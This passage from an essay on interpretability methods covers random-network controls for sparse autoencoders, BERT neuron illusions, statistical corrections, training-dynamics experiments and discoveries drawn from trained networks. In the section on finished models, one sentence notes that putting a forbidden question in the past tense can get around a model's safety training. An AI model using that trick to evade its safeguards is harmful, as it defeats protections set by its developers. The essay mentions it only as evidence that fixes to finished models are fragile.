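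In the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the version with changing embeddings scored close to 0.5. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

Random networks may produce readable features because text already has a suitable structure. Most words and topics are absent from most passages. Suppose the input is

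x = Dz + noise,

where z records which few of many possible properties are present and the columns of D are their directions. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise.

An autoencoder may still be able to recover z, because only the directions have changed. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make their input sparser, but they left open which effect matters more.

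The features did differ in a way the scores missed. For each feature, the team calculated the share pₜ of its activation that fell on each token t, and then the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ.

A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as you would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random models it tended to stay low, so most of their features probably just detected particular tokens.

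Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models. They cite earlier work in which readability scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers, and a study in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Useful chess ideas, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, are not necessarily rare in the way that most words are, so a random chess network may have less structure in its input to pass on.

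In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. They began with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. Some features were far more common than others, as in real models. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common, and the best recovered 43%.

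The researchers then trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. In some, they froze the features' directions at random values. In others, they froze the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. In a looser version, they let the directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at least 0.8.

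| Autoencoder | Share of variation accounted for | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Activating weights frozen | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The columns come from two autoencoder designs. The editing test replaces some of the feature values for a word like "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris.

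The looser version scored 0.88 for readability, close to the fully trained version's 0.90, but this may partly reflect learning. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A direction that must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

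The strictly frozen versions did clearly worse in both columns, so these measures partly reflect what an autoencoder learns. On another common measure, in which a classifier has to recognise a concept from the single best feature, the version with frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the usual measures, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

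### One neuron, three meanings

A feature can also look meaningful because researchers have examined it on only one kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 164,000 questions from Quora through BERT and looked at the ones that most activated neuron 221 in its last layer. These included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash, so a researcher who saw only the Quora results might naturally have concluded that the neuron responds to song titles.

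Among sentences from Wikipedia, however, the same neuron responded most strongly to those that began with a date and described a historical event. Among sentences from novels, it responded to those about people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

To find out how common this was, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections of text. They knew which collection each set came from, but not whether its sentences were random or had strongly activated a neuron or a random direction in the space of activations. Both people saw a pattern for 80% of the neurons tested and 82% of the random directions, compared with 14% of the random sets of sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

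BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in almost any direction are likely to be similar. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so the furthest sentences in one may be unrelated to those in another. A readable pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore weak evidence about the neuron, since the top sentences for a random direction would probably have one too.

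Some regularities did hold across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for words that became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. They found such a trend in 27.0% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia sentences, but only 7.4% in both. Neuron 221 may represent something too complicated to show in ten sentences. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several collections.

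### Searching 1,536 heads

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the ones that would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with a BERT model that had random weights. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and several components of its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive, at the usual 5% significance level.

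Consider a hypothetical language model with 1,536 attention heads, none of which has anything to do with a certain behaviour. A researcher who tests every head at the 1% level should expect

1,536 × 0.01 ≈ 15

false hits. Retesting only those heads on fresh data, again at the 1% level, leaves about 15 × 0.01 = 0.15. About one such search in seven would still end with a false hit.

The alternative is to use a stricter threshold from the start. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives

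0.01/1,536 ≈ 0.0000065.

The chance of even one false hit in the whole search is then at most 1%.

Suppose now that ten of the heads do matter, and that a test at the 1% level has an 80% chance of detecting each one. By testing and retesting, a researcher would find 10 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4 of them on average. With the corrected threshold, the researcher would find about 1.4 using only the first batch of data, or about 6.3 using both batches pooled (assuming roughly normal measurement errors). The two approaches therefore find about the same number of the heads that matter when they use the same data. The corrected threshold produces fewer false hits, but retesting takes less computation because only about 23 heads need a second measurement.

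Neither approach helps if an effect is real but has nothing to do with training. A network with random weights still passes on information about which words a sentence contains, so a probe may be able to predict sentiment from its activations, even on new sentences. More data would only confirm the result. To find out whether training contributed anything, a researcher can repeat the analysis on B random networks and calculate

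p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high)/(B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or just under 0.05, which is low enough for one claim chosen in advance. Reaching the corrected threshold for 1,536 heads would take 153,599 random networks. Researchers can use far fewer if they compare the highest score of any head in the trained network with the highest score in each random one. This accounts for the search across all heads, so 20 random networks are again enough at the 5% level.

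*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other comparisons that require few resources, including shuffled labels, networks with one random block and partly trained checkpoints. These test different things. For example, a comparison with a fully random network might show that training mattered, but not that a particular block mattered.

The paper's broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. An explanation e should answer a stated range of questions q about the network, such as what the output would be if a certain head were switched off. Its error is

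L(e) = average over q of D(the network's answer, e's answer),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. Researchers should state the questions, the kinds of explanation they considered and the measure D, then report the error and its uncertainty. If several explanations do equally well, they should report all of them. In the dispute over permutations, for example, two different accounts were consistent with the same ablation. Asking fewer questions can't settle such a dispute, because it removes evidence that might have ruled out one of the accounts.

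One objection is that these failures are specific to particular methods and better methods will fix them. The paper replies that many of the fixes so far have been statistical ones that researchers introduced case by case. It exempts exploratory work, which seems right, since those results still need a later test.

### From a pattern to a mechanism

Passing these controls is not enough to establish a mechanism. The table gives a test for each step that Hu and colleagues distinguish, including a random-network control for the first.

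| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The information is present | Train a probe, and compare it with a probe on a random network |
| The network uses it | Change or remove the information, and check whether later activations or the output change as expected |
| The part has a particular role | Predict which later quantities should change and which should not, then intervene |
| The roles fit together | Disturb the parts and the paths between them, alone and in combination, and measure the steps in between |
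| The account holds elsewhere | Repeat the tests on other inputs, seeds and models |

Researchers don't have to go through the claims in this order, and a later result may lead them to return to an earlier one. For example, they may find that they should have studied a group of neurons instead of a single one.

A neuroscience experiment tested how the two sides of a region at the front of the mouse brain work together. While a mouse prepares to move, the activity of neurons on both sides predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the end of the waiting period. The comparison suggested that each side can maintain the plan and help restore the other, which silencing one side alone would not have shown.

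Neural networks can compensate in a similar way. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer. When a researcher ablates it, a later head adds 2 more than usual, so the score falls by only 1. The researcher might conclude that the first head hardly matters, but holding the later head at its usual value would reveal the full effect of 3. The drop of 1 measures how much the network depends on the head, while the drop of 3 measures what the head contributes directly. The amount of compensation also varies between inputs, so averaging over many inputs does not remove the problem.

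If either of two heads can perform a task by itself, ablating them one at a time may show no effect. A researcher can ablate pairs, but 1,536 heads form 1,178,880 pairs. Testing every pair at the 1% level would produce almost 12,000 false hits, so it is better to have a specific reason to suspect a pair before testing it.

Some researchers avoid removing parts altogether. They run the network on one input and replace part of its activation with the corresponding part from another input. To change only what lies along a direction v of length 1, they use

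h ← h + (v · h′ − v · h)v,

where h′ is the activation from the other input. If v represents the country a city is in, the model's answer should change to the other country. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that this can produce an illusion, because the replacement may activate a different pathway from the one the model normally uses.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the method in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition of an illusion is so broad that it covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions seen in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. They also say that the examples have been useful to the field. Controls are still needed even if the definition is too broad. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites later work in which related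 methods produced explanations even for random networks when allowed enough flexibility in matching an explanation to a network.

Researchers often leave the last claim in the table untested. According to Biderman and colleagues, most studies of circuits examine a single model, and often a single checkpoint, so they can't show whether another seed or a change in training would produce the same circuit. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the answer can depend on the level of description. In some language models, the algorithm stayed much the same during training and across model sizes, while the heads and neurons that carried it out changed. Similarly, sparse autoencoders with different seeds learned different features, but each set covered much the same part of the activation space.

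## Retraining experiments and the limits of finished models

Comparing a trained network with a random one can show that training produced a structure, but not that the finished network still uses it. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, based a general objection on this point in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). She calls researchers "creationists" if they examine only the final state of a network and explain what they find by the purpose it seems to serve, and she admits to having published such work herself.

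### Leftovers of training

Saphra compares training to evolution. Humans have a tailbone because their ancestors had tails, and a network may likewise contain structures that helped early in training and now do nothing. Other structures might be side effects that never helped.

Her later essay *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* uses an African bird, the tawny-flanked prinia, to illustrate the problem. The markings on prinia eggs differ from one mother to the next. European scientists concluded from looking at the eggs that the markings were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed instead that they help a prinia tell her own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. His account has better support. For example, when a host species spreads to an island without such parasites, its eggs lose their intricate markings over generations.

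Saphra thinks ablation can mislead in two ways. Some attention heads may be useful only early in training, before the network learns a better method. If other parts of the network have adjusted to those heads, for instance by cancelling the noise they add, removing the heads does damage even though they no longer serve their original purpose. Researchers may also dismiss a structure because ablating it does nothing, even though the network could not have reached its final state without it.

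She doesn't claim that every question requires studying a model's training history. Researchers can establish from a finished model that a neuron responds to a certain property, or that some information is accessible. She also accepts that causal claims require interventions, not just observations of training. At a minimum, she asks researchers to repeat their analysis on several checkpoints.

She gives an example from her own work. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers with different seeds and found that the models fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training runs got trapped in one cluster or another, but one cluster might have contained slower runs that would later move to the other. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some models did move to the better cluster.

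Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, build on the objection by setting three research goals: to predict a property of a model from its training setup before the run finishes, to intervene when a run is heading toward an undesirable result, and to design a training procedure that reliably produces chosen properties. Scaling laws meet the first goal for loss, but the third is much further off. For example, a developer might want the share of women in an image generator's pictures of each profession to match employment statistics. Matching those proportions in the training images is not enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that reliably produces them in the output.

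They treat these abilities only as signs of understanding, because someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what causes it. Two structures that researchers first noticed in finished networks show what more they can learn by intervening during training.

### Neurons that prefer one class

Image classifiers often contain neurons that respond much more strongly to one class of image, such as cats, than to any other. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues ablated single neurons in trained classifiers and found that the selective ones were no more important than the rest, although one might expect a network to rely on its cat-selective neurons to recognise cats.

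But selective neurons might back one another up, and an ablation can't show whether a network needs to learn them in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They measured each unit's selectivity as

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on the others. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. They then trained networks to minimise

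classification loss − α × (average SI).

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks with different seeds for each setting.

| Network and image collection | Selectivity reduced by a factor of | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 2.5 | None |
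| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | about 20 | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 5 | Fell by 0.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 10 | Fell by about 1% |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward tested lowered it somewhat, and the largest lowered it to about 25%.

A network could have kept its selectivity despite the penalty by spreading it over combinations of units, which the index does not measure. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective combinations they could find, and these had also become less selective.

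Describing this work in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra said that a model prevented from developing such neurons "actually improves", but that was true of only one of the three networks. The safer conclusion is that these classifiers learn far more selectivity than they need. The index is also limited because it gives a low score to a unit that carries some information about many classes.

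Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why networks develop class selectivity when they don't need it. They trained ResNet-50, a larger classifier, on the ImageNet collection for 90 epochs and measured selectivity after each epoch. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four of the network's main blocks. It fell within a few epochs in the first three blocks but stayed high in the last block, next to the output.

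They repeated the penalty experiment on the first three blocks, with a much stronger penalty (α = −20) and different starting times. Networks penalised from the beginning were clearly less accurate. Networks penalised from the end of the first epoch, or from the fifth epoch onward, did almost as well as ordinary ones.

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective neurons in the early and middle layers are left over from the first few epochs of training, when the network needed them. They suspect that an untrained network behaves almost like a linear function, so later layers can use crude class signals from earlier layers as a shortcut. The activations of early and late layers were indeed much more alike at the start of training than afterwards. But they say they don't know how the early selectivity helps the network train.

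Leavitt and Morcos also applied their penalty from the beginning, but it did little harm, probably because it was weaker. At α = −1, the setting that most improved ResNet18, the penalty barely changed ResNet-50's performance, no matter when it began. A strong enough penalty also hurt ResNet18's performance.

The evidence that selective neurons matter early in training is weaker than the evidence that they are dispensable later. Ablating the most selective neurons did more damage in early epochs than in late ones, though less clearly in the second block. But in all three blocks, ablating random neurons did more damage at every stage of training. When the researchers lifted the strong penalty after a few epochs, the network slowly recovered over 20 epochs or more, so lasting harm required a penalty that began at the start and never stopped. This suggests that the first epoch is a good time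 to learn selective features but not the only one. The word "vestige" also doesn't apply to the last block, where ablating selective neurons did more damage than ablating random ones throughout training.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

The second structure fared better. In 2019, Kevin Clark and colleagues found attention heads in BERT that link grammatically related words. The same year, Elena Voita and colleagues found that removing such heads from a trained model hurt its performance more than removing others. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues called this pattern syntactic attention structure and asked whether BERT needs it to learn grammar.

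They first compared 25 copies of BERT, identical except for the random seed, that Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues had trained for *The MultiBERTs* (2021). If syntactic attention matters, the copies with more of it should be better at grammar. Saphra, one of the researchers, reports in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* that they found no significant correlation between syntactic attention and either grammatical ability or loss. The copies may have been too alike in their syntactic attention for a correlation to show.

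Chen and colleagues then trained BERT again with three seeds and tracked two scores. The attention score measured how often the model's attention picked out the word that each word depends on in the sentence. The grammar score measured how often the model preferred the correct sentence in pairs that differ in a point of grammar. Neither score changed much for about 20,000 steps. Then the attention score rose abruptly and the loss began to drop steeply. After the attention score levelled off, the grammar score rose sharply while the loss was still falling. The steep drop in loss ended by about step 30,000.

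This order of events fits the idea that the model needs syntactic attention before it can handle difficult grammar, but both could also depend on some third change. So the researchers intervened, by minimising

L + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where L is the usual loss, the sums run over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the largest attention weight that any head gives to the link. A positive λ discourages attention between such words and a negative λ encourages it.

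| Treatment throughout training | Syntactic attention | Grammar | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged | Appeared earlier | Improved earlier | Better at first, worse later |
| Discouraged | No sudden rise | Stayed poor | Worse at first and in the long run |

Changing the attention structure also changed the models' grammatical ability, which is much stronger evidence than either 2019 study could offer. However, a penalty on attention between related words also blocks the most direct route for any information to pass between them. The models without syntactic attention may have failed at grammar because they lacked this general route, rather than syntactic attention in particular. Similarly penalizing attention between unrelated words that are equally close together would help separate the two explanations.

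Unexpectedly, the loss of the models with suppressed attention had its own sudden drop at about 6,000 steps, and these models briefly outperformed the others. Chen and colleagues infer that BERT has another useful strategy available early in training, and that syntactic attention competes with it.

They tested this by penalizing syntactic attention only at the start of training. When the penalty was lifted after 3,000 steps, models did better than ordinary ones at step 100,000, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Models still penalized after the drop at step 6,000 did worse, and their syntactic attention remained blocked long after the penalty ended. The worst time to lift the penalty was during the drop. Researchers could not have found this competition by examining a finished BERT, because ordinary training lets syntactic attention develop unhindered.

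Saphra is therefore right about what can go wrong, but the two cases give no reason to think that most findings from finished models are wrong. The researchers who first studied syntactic attention guessed its importance correctly. The guess about selective neurons was mostly wrong, but ablating finished networks had raised the first serious doubt two years before anyone tried the penalty.

### What changes with the seed

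Sellam and colleagues trained their 25 copies of BERT because thousands of papers had drawn conclusions about BERT from a single set of weights.

The researchers also used each copy in a system that decides which person a pronoun refers to, and tested it on sentences that mention 60 occupations. Accuracy was similar for all the copies, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points. But the correlation between a system's choice of "he" or "she" and the real proportions of men and women in each occupation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the seed. Someone who studied only one copy could therefore have reported anything from a weak association between jobs and gender in BERT to a strong one.

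The same variation can hide or mimic the effect of a remedy. Sellam and colleagues trained each copy for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she". Afterwards the correlations ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps with the original range, so comparing one treated model with one untreated model could have shown a drop, a rise or no change. Comparing each copy before and after the extra training showed an average drop of 0.16.

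To judge whether such a difference is real, they draw 25 seeds at random from the 25 they have, allowing repeats, and do the same with the test items. They recalculate the difference on this sample and repeat the procedure 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of samples in which the difference is reversed. For the extra training, it was 0.001.

Resampling both the seeds and the occupations matters. The team also trained 25 new copies from scratch on swapped text, and these had a slightly lower average correlation than the copies with extra training (0.19 compared with 0.26). When the researchers resampled only the seeds, p was 0.005, which looks convincing. When they resampled the occupations too, p was 0.13, because their evidence covered many models but only 60 occupations.

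Mechanisms also vary, though not at every level. Tigges and colleagues found in 2024 that a circuit's algorithm can persist while its neurons change. Biderman and colleagues therefore conclude that a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes the wrong level, since it may hold for only one set of weights. Even a broader description may not hold for every model, because in some settings the algorithm itself differs between seeds, and models then behave differently on unusual inputs. Sparse autoencoders add variation from their own seeds, which Paulo and Belrose studied in 2025.

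Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks can also develop similar representations despite having different seeds, designs or even kinds of data, and that the similarity increases as networks become larger and better. But how similar they appear depends heavily on the measure, and researchers haven't agreed on which one to use. For example, two networks could place the same images in similar positions relative to one another without having any matching neurons.

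Variation between runs can also be useful. In her interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra described using it to find out which internal structures go with which behaviour. If a structure and a behaviour rise and fall together across many seeds, with everything else held constant, they are probably linked. Biderman and colleagues mention a 2025 study of this kind that needed hundreds of small models. As the BERT result shows, a missing correlation proves less, because the structure may hardly vary between seeds.

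### The case for studying finished models

The simplest reply to Saphra is that retraining takes too much computation. One of the 25 BERT runs took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, and BERT is tiny by current standards. By the 6ND rule, one run of Chinchilla, a model from 2022, takes more than 3,000 times as much computation. Saphra grants part of this, telling Quanta Magazine that companies rarely release checkpoints and that researchers hardly ever see more than one run of a large model.

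Using checkpoints that someone else has saved takes less compute than retraining, but it limits what a researcher can see. Sellam and colleagues released 28 checkpoints for each of five runs, the first at step 20,000. That is too late to catch a change like the drop in loss that Chen and colleagues saw at around step 6,000 in their suppressed models. Researchers also can't change what happened before the first saved checkpoint. For the largest models, outside researchers will probably have to experiment on small models and hope that the results carry over.

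Another reply is that people often want to know about one particular model. A company about to release a chatbot needs to know what that chatbot does, and it matters little whether another seed would have produced the same circuit. Biderman and colleagues agree that such knowledge is useful for product testing and legal compliance, and that immediate safeguards are often necessary, but they object that repairs to finished models tend to be fragile. For example, fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and putting a forbidden question in the past tense can get around it.

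A structure's history is also an unreliable guide to what it does now. Yin and Steinhardt found that many of the attention heads that represent a task began as induction heads. Someone who judged those heads by what they did early in training would misdescribe the finished model. A structure's history can be evidence that it is a leftover, but to show that it now does nothing, researchers still have to test the finished network, and those tests have all the difficulties of ablation.

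Finally, researchers have to notice a structure before they can study how it forms. Chen and colleagues took their measure of syntactic attention from Clark and colleagues' work on a finished BERT, and without it they wouldn't have known what to track or penalise. Researchers likewise found induction heads in small trained transformers before studying how they form during training.

Simon and colleagues use this exchange to argue for a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. They compare it to physics, and the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology. In their account, theorists have already taken problems from the study of mechanisms, building simplified models of how induction heads form and of why networks that learn arithmetic represent numbers as waves. Older theory often assumed very simple data, and these findings gave theorists cases in which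 the link between the structure of the data and the learned mechanism is unusually clear.

Simon and colleagues also expect a theory of training to help researchers who take networks apart. These researchers usually assume that features correspond to directions, that a mechanism occupies a limited part of the network, and that only a few features matter for any one input. A theory of training could show when these assumptions should hold and when they should fail. So far, theorists have mostly done this for networks much simpler than a language model, and Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of "feature" among the unsolved problems.

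## Findings about the world drawn from trained networks

Researchers sometimes examine a trained network to learn about the subject of its training data. If a network can predict one property of a knot from others, for example, those properties must be connected, and a mathematician may be able to work out the connection and prove it. Researchers have studied networks trained on knots, molecules, chess and proteins and made claims about those subjects based on what they found.

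### A theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Two knots count as the same if you can bend one into the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart by their invariants, which are quantities that don't change when the knot bends. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others are geometric. For most knots, the surrounding space has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, and its volume and other measurements are invariants of the knot. Researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds.

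Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, used existing software to calculate invariants for about 2.7 million knots, then trained a small network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. The network was right for 78% of new knots, compared with a baseline of 25%, and was never off by more than 2. This was good evidence that the signature and the geometric measurements were connected.

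To find out which measurements mattered, they calculated

rᵢ = average over knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

for each input xᵢ, where L is the loss. This resembles the simplest kind of saliency map, averaged over many examples. Three inputs stood out, and all of them describe the surface of a tube around the knot. Cut open and flattened, this surface is a parallelogram. One side, λ, corresponds to a trip along the knot, and the other, μ, to a trip around the tube. Because λ is an ordinary number and μ a complex one, they make three inputs. A new network that received only these three did as well as the original, which is a more direct test of their importance than the gradient.

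The mathematicians combined the three inputs into a new quantity,

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ)/|μ|²,

which measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. The slope turned out to be roughly twice the signature σ. For one knot, λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.28 + 0.51i, which gives a slope of about −18.6. Its signature is −8. A straight line fitted to the slope alone predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, the same as the network.

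Their first conjecture was that some constants c₁ and c₂ satisfy

|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

for every hyperbolic knot. Several large datasets supported it, but it is false. The researchers found counterexamples among about 36,000 knots that they had constructed for the purpose. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, explain what goes wrong. Suppose three strands of a knot run in the same direction, and you add q full twists to them. For large q, the slope is about −9q and twice the signature is about −8q, give or take a constant. The difference therefore grows with q, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. Ordinary collections of knots probably contain few with such long twists, so millions of examples had not exposed the problem.

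The theorem they proved allows for this by including the injectivity radius, the radius of the largest ball that fits around every point outside the tube without overlapping itself:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume/(injectivity radius)³.

Long twists make this radius small, so the limit on the right rises.

Davis (2021) argues in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* that the network played a modest part in this. He divides the project into eleven steps and counts two that used machine learning. He thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough, because there were only a dozen inputs and only three mattered. The mathematicians' own account lends this some support. Davies and colleagues write that they began with scatter plots of pairs of invariants, and that the strongest and most surprising correlation was between the signature and the real part of μ. Elsewhere they credit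 machine learning with this observation, so it is unclear whether they first noticed the correlation in the plots or through machine learning.

Later work also suggests that the problem was easy for a computer. *KAN* (2024) introduces a type of network in which each connection applies a learned curve instead of multiplying by a weight. One such network reached 81.6% accuracy with about 200 adjustable values, while the original network had hundreds of thousands. The paper also mentions an unpublished result from Georgia Tech, in which an ordinary network with 60 adjustable values reached 80%. Yet the relationship had gone unnoticed in a well-studied field, so the decisive step may have been to put the two kinds of invariant in one table.

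The two teams disagree about which input matters most. According to *KAN*, the original analysis identified the imaginary part of μ as most important, while the newer network relied mainly on the real part. Used alone, the real part gave 65.0% accuracy and the imaginary part 43.8%. The disagreement doesn't affect the theorem, because its proof uses neither network.

Davis thinks the network contributed more to Davies and colleagues' other result, which concerns pairs of permutations. Each pair has a graph, with up to 362,880 nodes in their data, and a short polynomial. According to a conjecture that was then 40 years old, the graph determines the polynomial. The researchers examined a network that predicted the polynomial from the graph. They unexpectedly found that certain kinds of edge were more common than usual in the parts of the graph that mattered to its predictions, although the network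 had never received labels for the edges. This led them to a way of splitting each graph in two, and they proved that one particular split gives the polynomial. They also conjectured that any split of this type gives it, which would prove the old conjecture. The new conjecture agreed with the roughly three million graphs they checked, but the false conjecture about knots had also agreed with large datasets.

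### A class of antibiotics

In 2023, Felix Wong and colleagues used neural networks to look for a new structural class of antibiotics, a group of antibiotics that share a chemical core. They tested 39,312 compounds against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and measured whether they harmed human cells. They then trained graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds, to predict antibiotic activity and toxicity to human cells, and applied them to 12,076,365 other compounds.

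To understand the predictions, the team looked for the part of each promising molecule that was responsible for its high score. They used Monte Carlo tree search, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*. A program removes outer parts of the molecule, uses the network to score what remains, and repeats this along many different paths, concentrating on the promising ones. The goal is to find a small piece that still scores well, which the researchers call a rationale. Molecules with the same rationale form a possible class.

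The team then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Those that worked against *S. aureus* belonged to the proposed classes more often than expected by chance. One class worked against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and the bacteria did not readily become resistant to it. It also reduced the number of bacteria in mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh. Further experiments suggested that the compounds disrupt the electrical and chemical gradient across the bacterial membrane.

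*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this study with the earlier discovery of halicin. In 2020, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues found halicin with a network whose predictions they could not explain. It is chemically unlike known antibiotics, with a similarity score of about 0.21, where 1 would mean the same structural features. So researchers can find a new drug without an explanation. With one, chemists can also see which part of a molecule they should probably keep when they design variants.

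However, a rationale is only a piece of the molecule that the network scores highly. It may be what makes the molecule active, or it may just have often appeared alongside the active part in the training compounds. Chemists could find out which by altering that piece and testing the resulting molecules on bacteria.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In a 1,000-game match reported in 2018, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. It therefore seemed likely to have learned things about chess that people didn't know.

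In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues trained probes to read human chess concepts, such as the balance of material, from the network's activations at different points in training. Many became readable as training went on. But researchers can't use a probe to discover an unknown concept, because they have to supply examples of the concept first.

Lisa Schut and colleagues found a way around this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2025). They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse one it had considered. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the two lines, they looked for a direction v that satisfied

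v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

across many such pairs while using as few units as possible. A direction like this might represent a reason for preferring the better line, even if no human has a name for it.

Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group, describe how the researchers then narrowed the candidate concepts. They kept a concept only if a student network could learn it from examples, since a person probably couldn't learn a concept that no network could. They also required the concept to be rare in human games. Finally, they gave four grandmasters chess problems to solve before and after studying examples of AlphaZero's play.

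All four players improved. The Bau Lab notes describe one concept in which a player makes quiet moves until the opponent has no good reply, and report that accuracy rose from 40% to 65% after study. The notes are a secondary account and don't give scores for each player, so these figures are best treated as rough.

The study compared four grandmasters with their own earlier results, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of problem. The scoring also treated AlphaZero's choice as the right answer, so the grandmasters learned to agree with AlphaZero more often. This is probably an improvement, given how well AlphaZero plays, but the experiment didn't test it separately. Researchers could run the kind of outside test that Hu and colleagues call for by having an unrelated program judge the moves, or by checking whether the grandmasters get better results from similar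 positions in real games.

### Features in a protein model

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict amino acids hidden from it. In *InterPLM* (2025), Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a protein language model from Meta, and compared the resulting features with the labels in Swiss-Prot, a protein database that experts maintain. Up to 2,548 features in a single layer matched known biological concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules, and these features covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 individual neurons in a layer matched a concept, and they covered only 15.

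Most of these matches are rediscoveries. They help check the method, but a new claim about biology has to come from a feature that doesn't match the database. One feature that normally marked the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes, was also active on a protein with no such label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou proposed that the protein should have had the label, and another database, InterPro, supported this.

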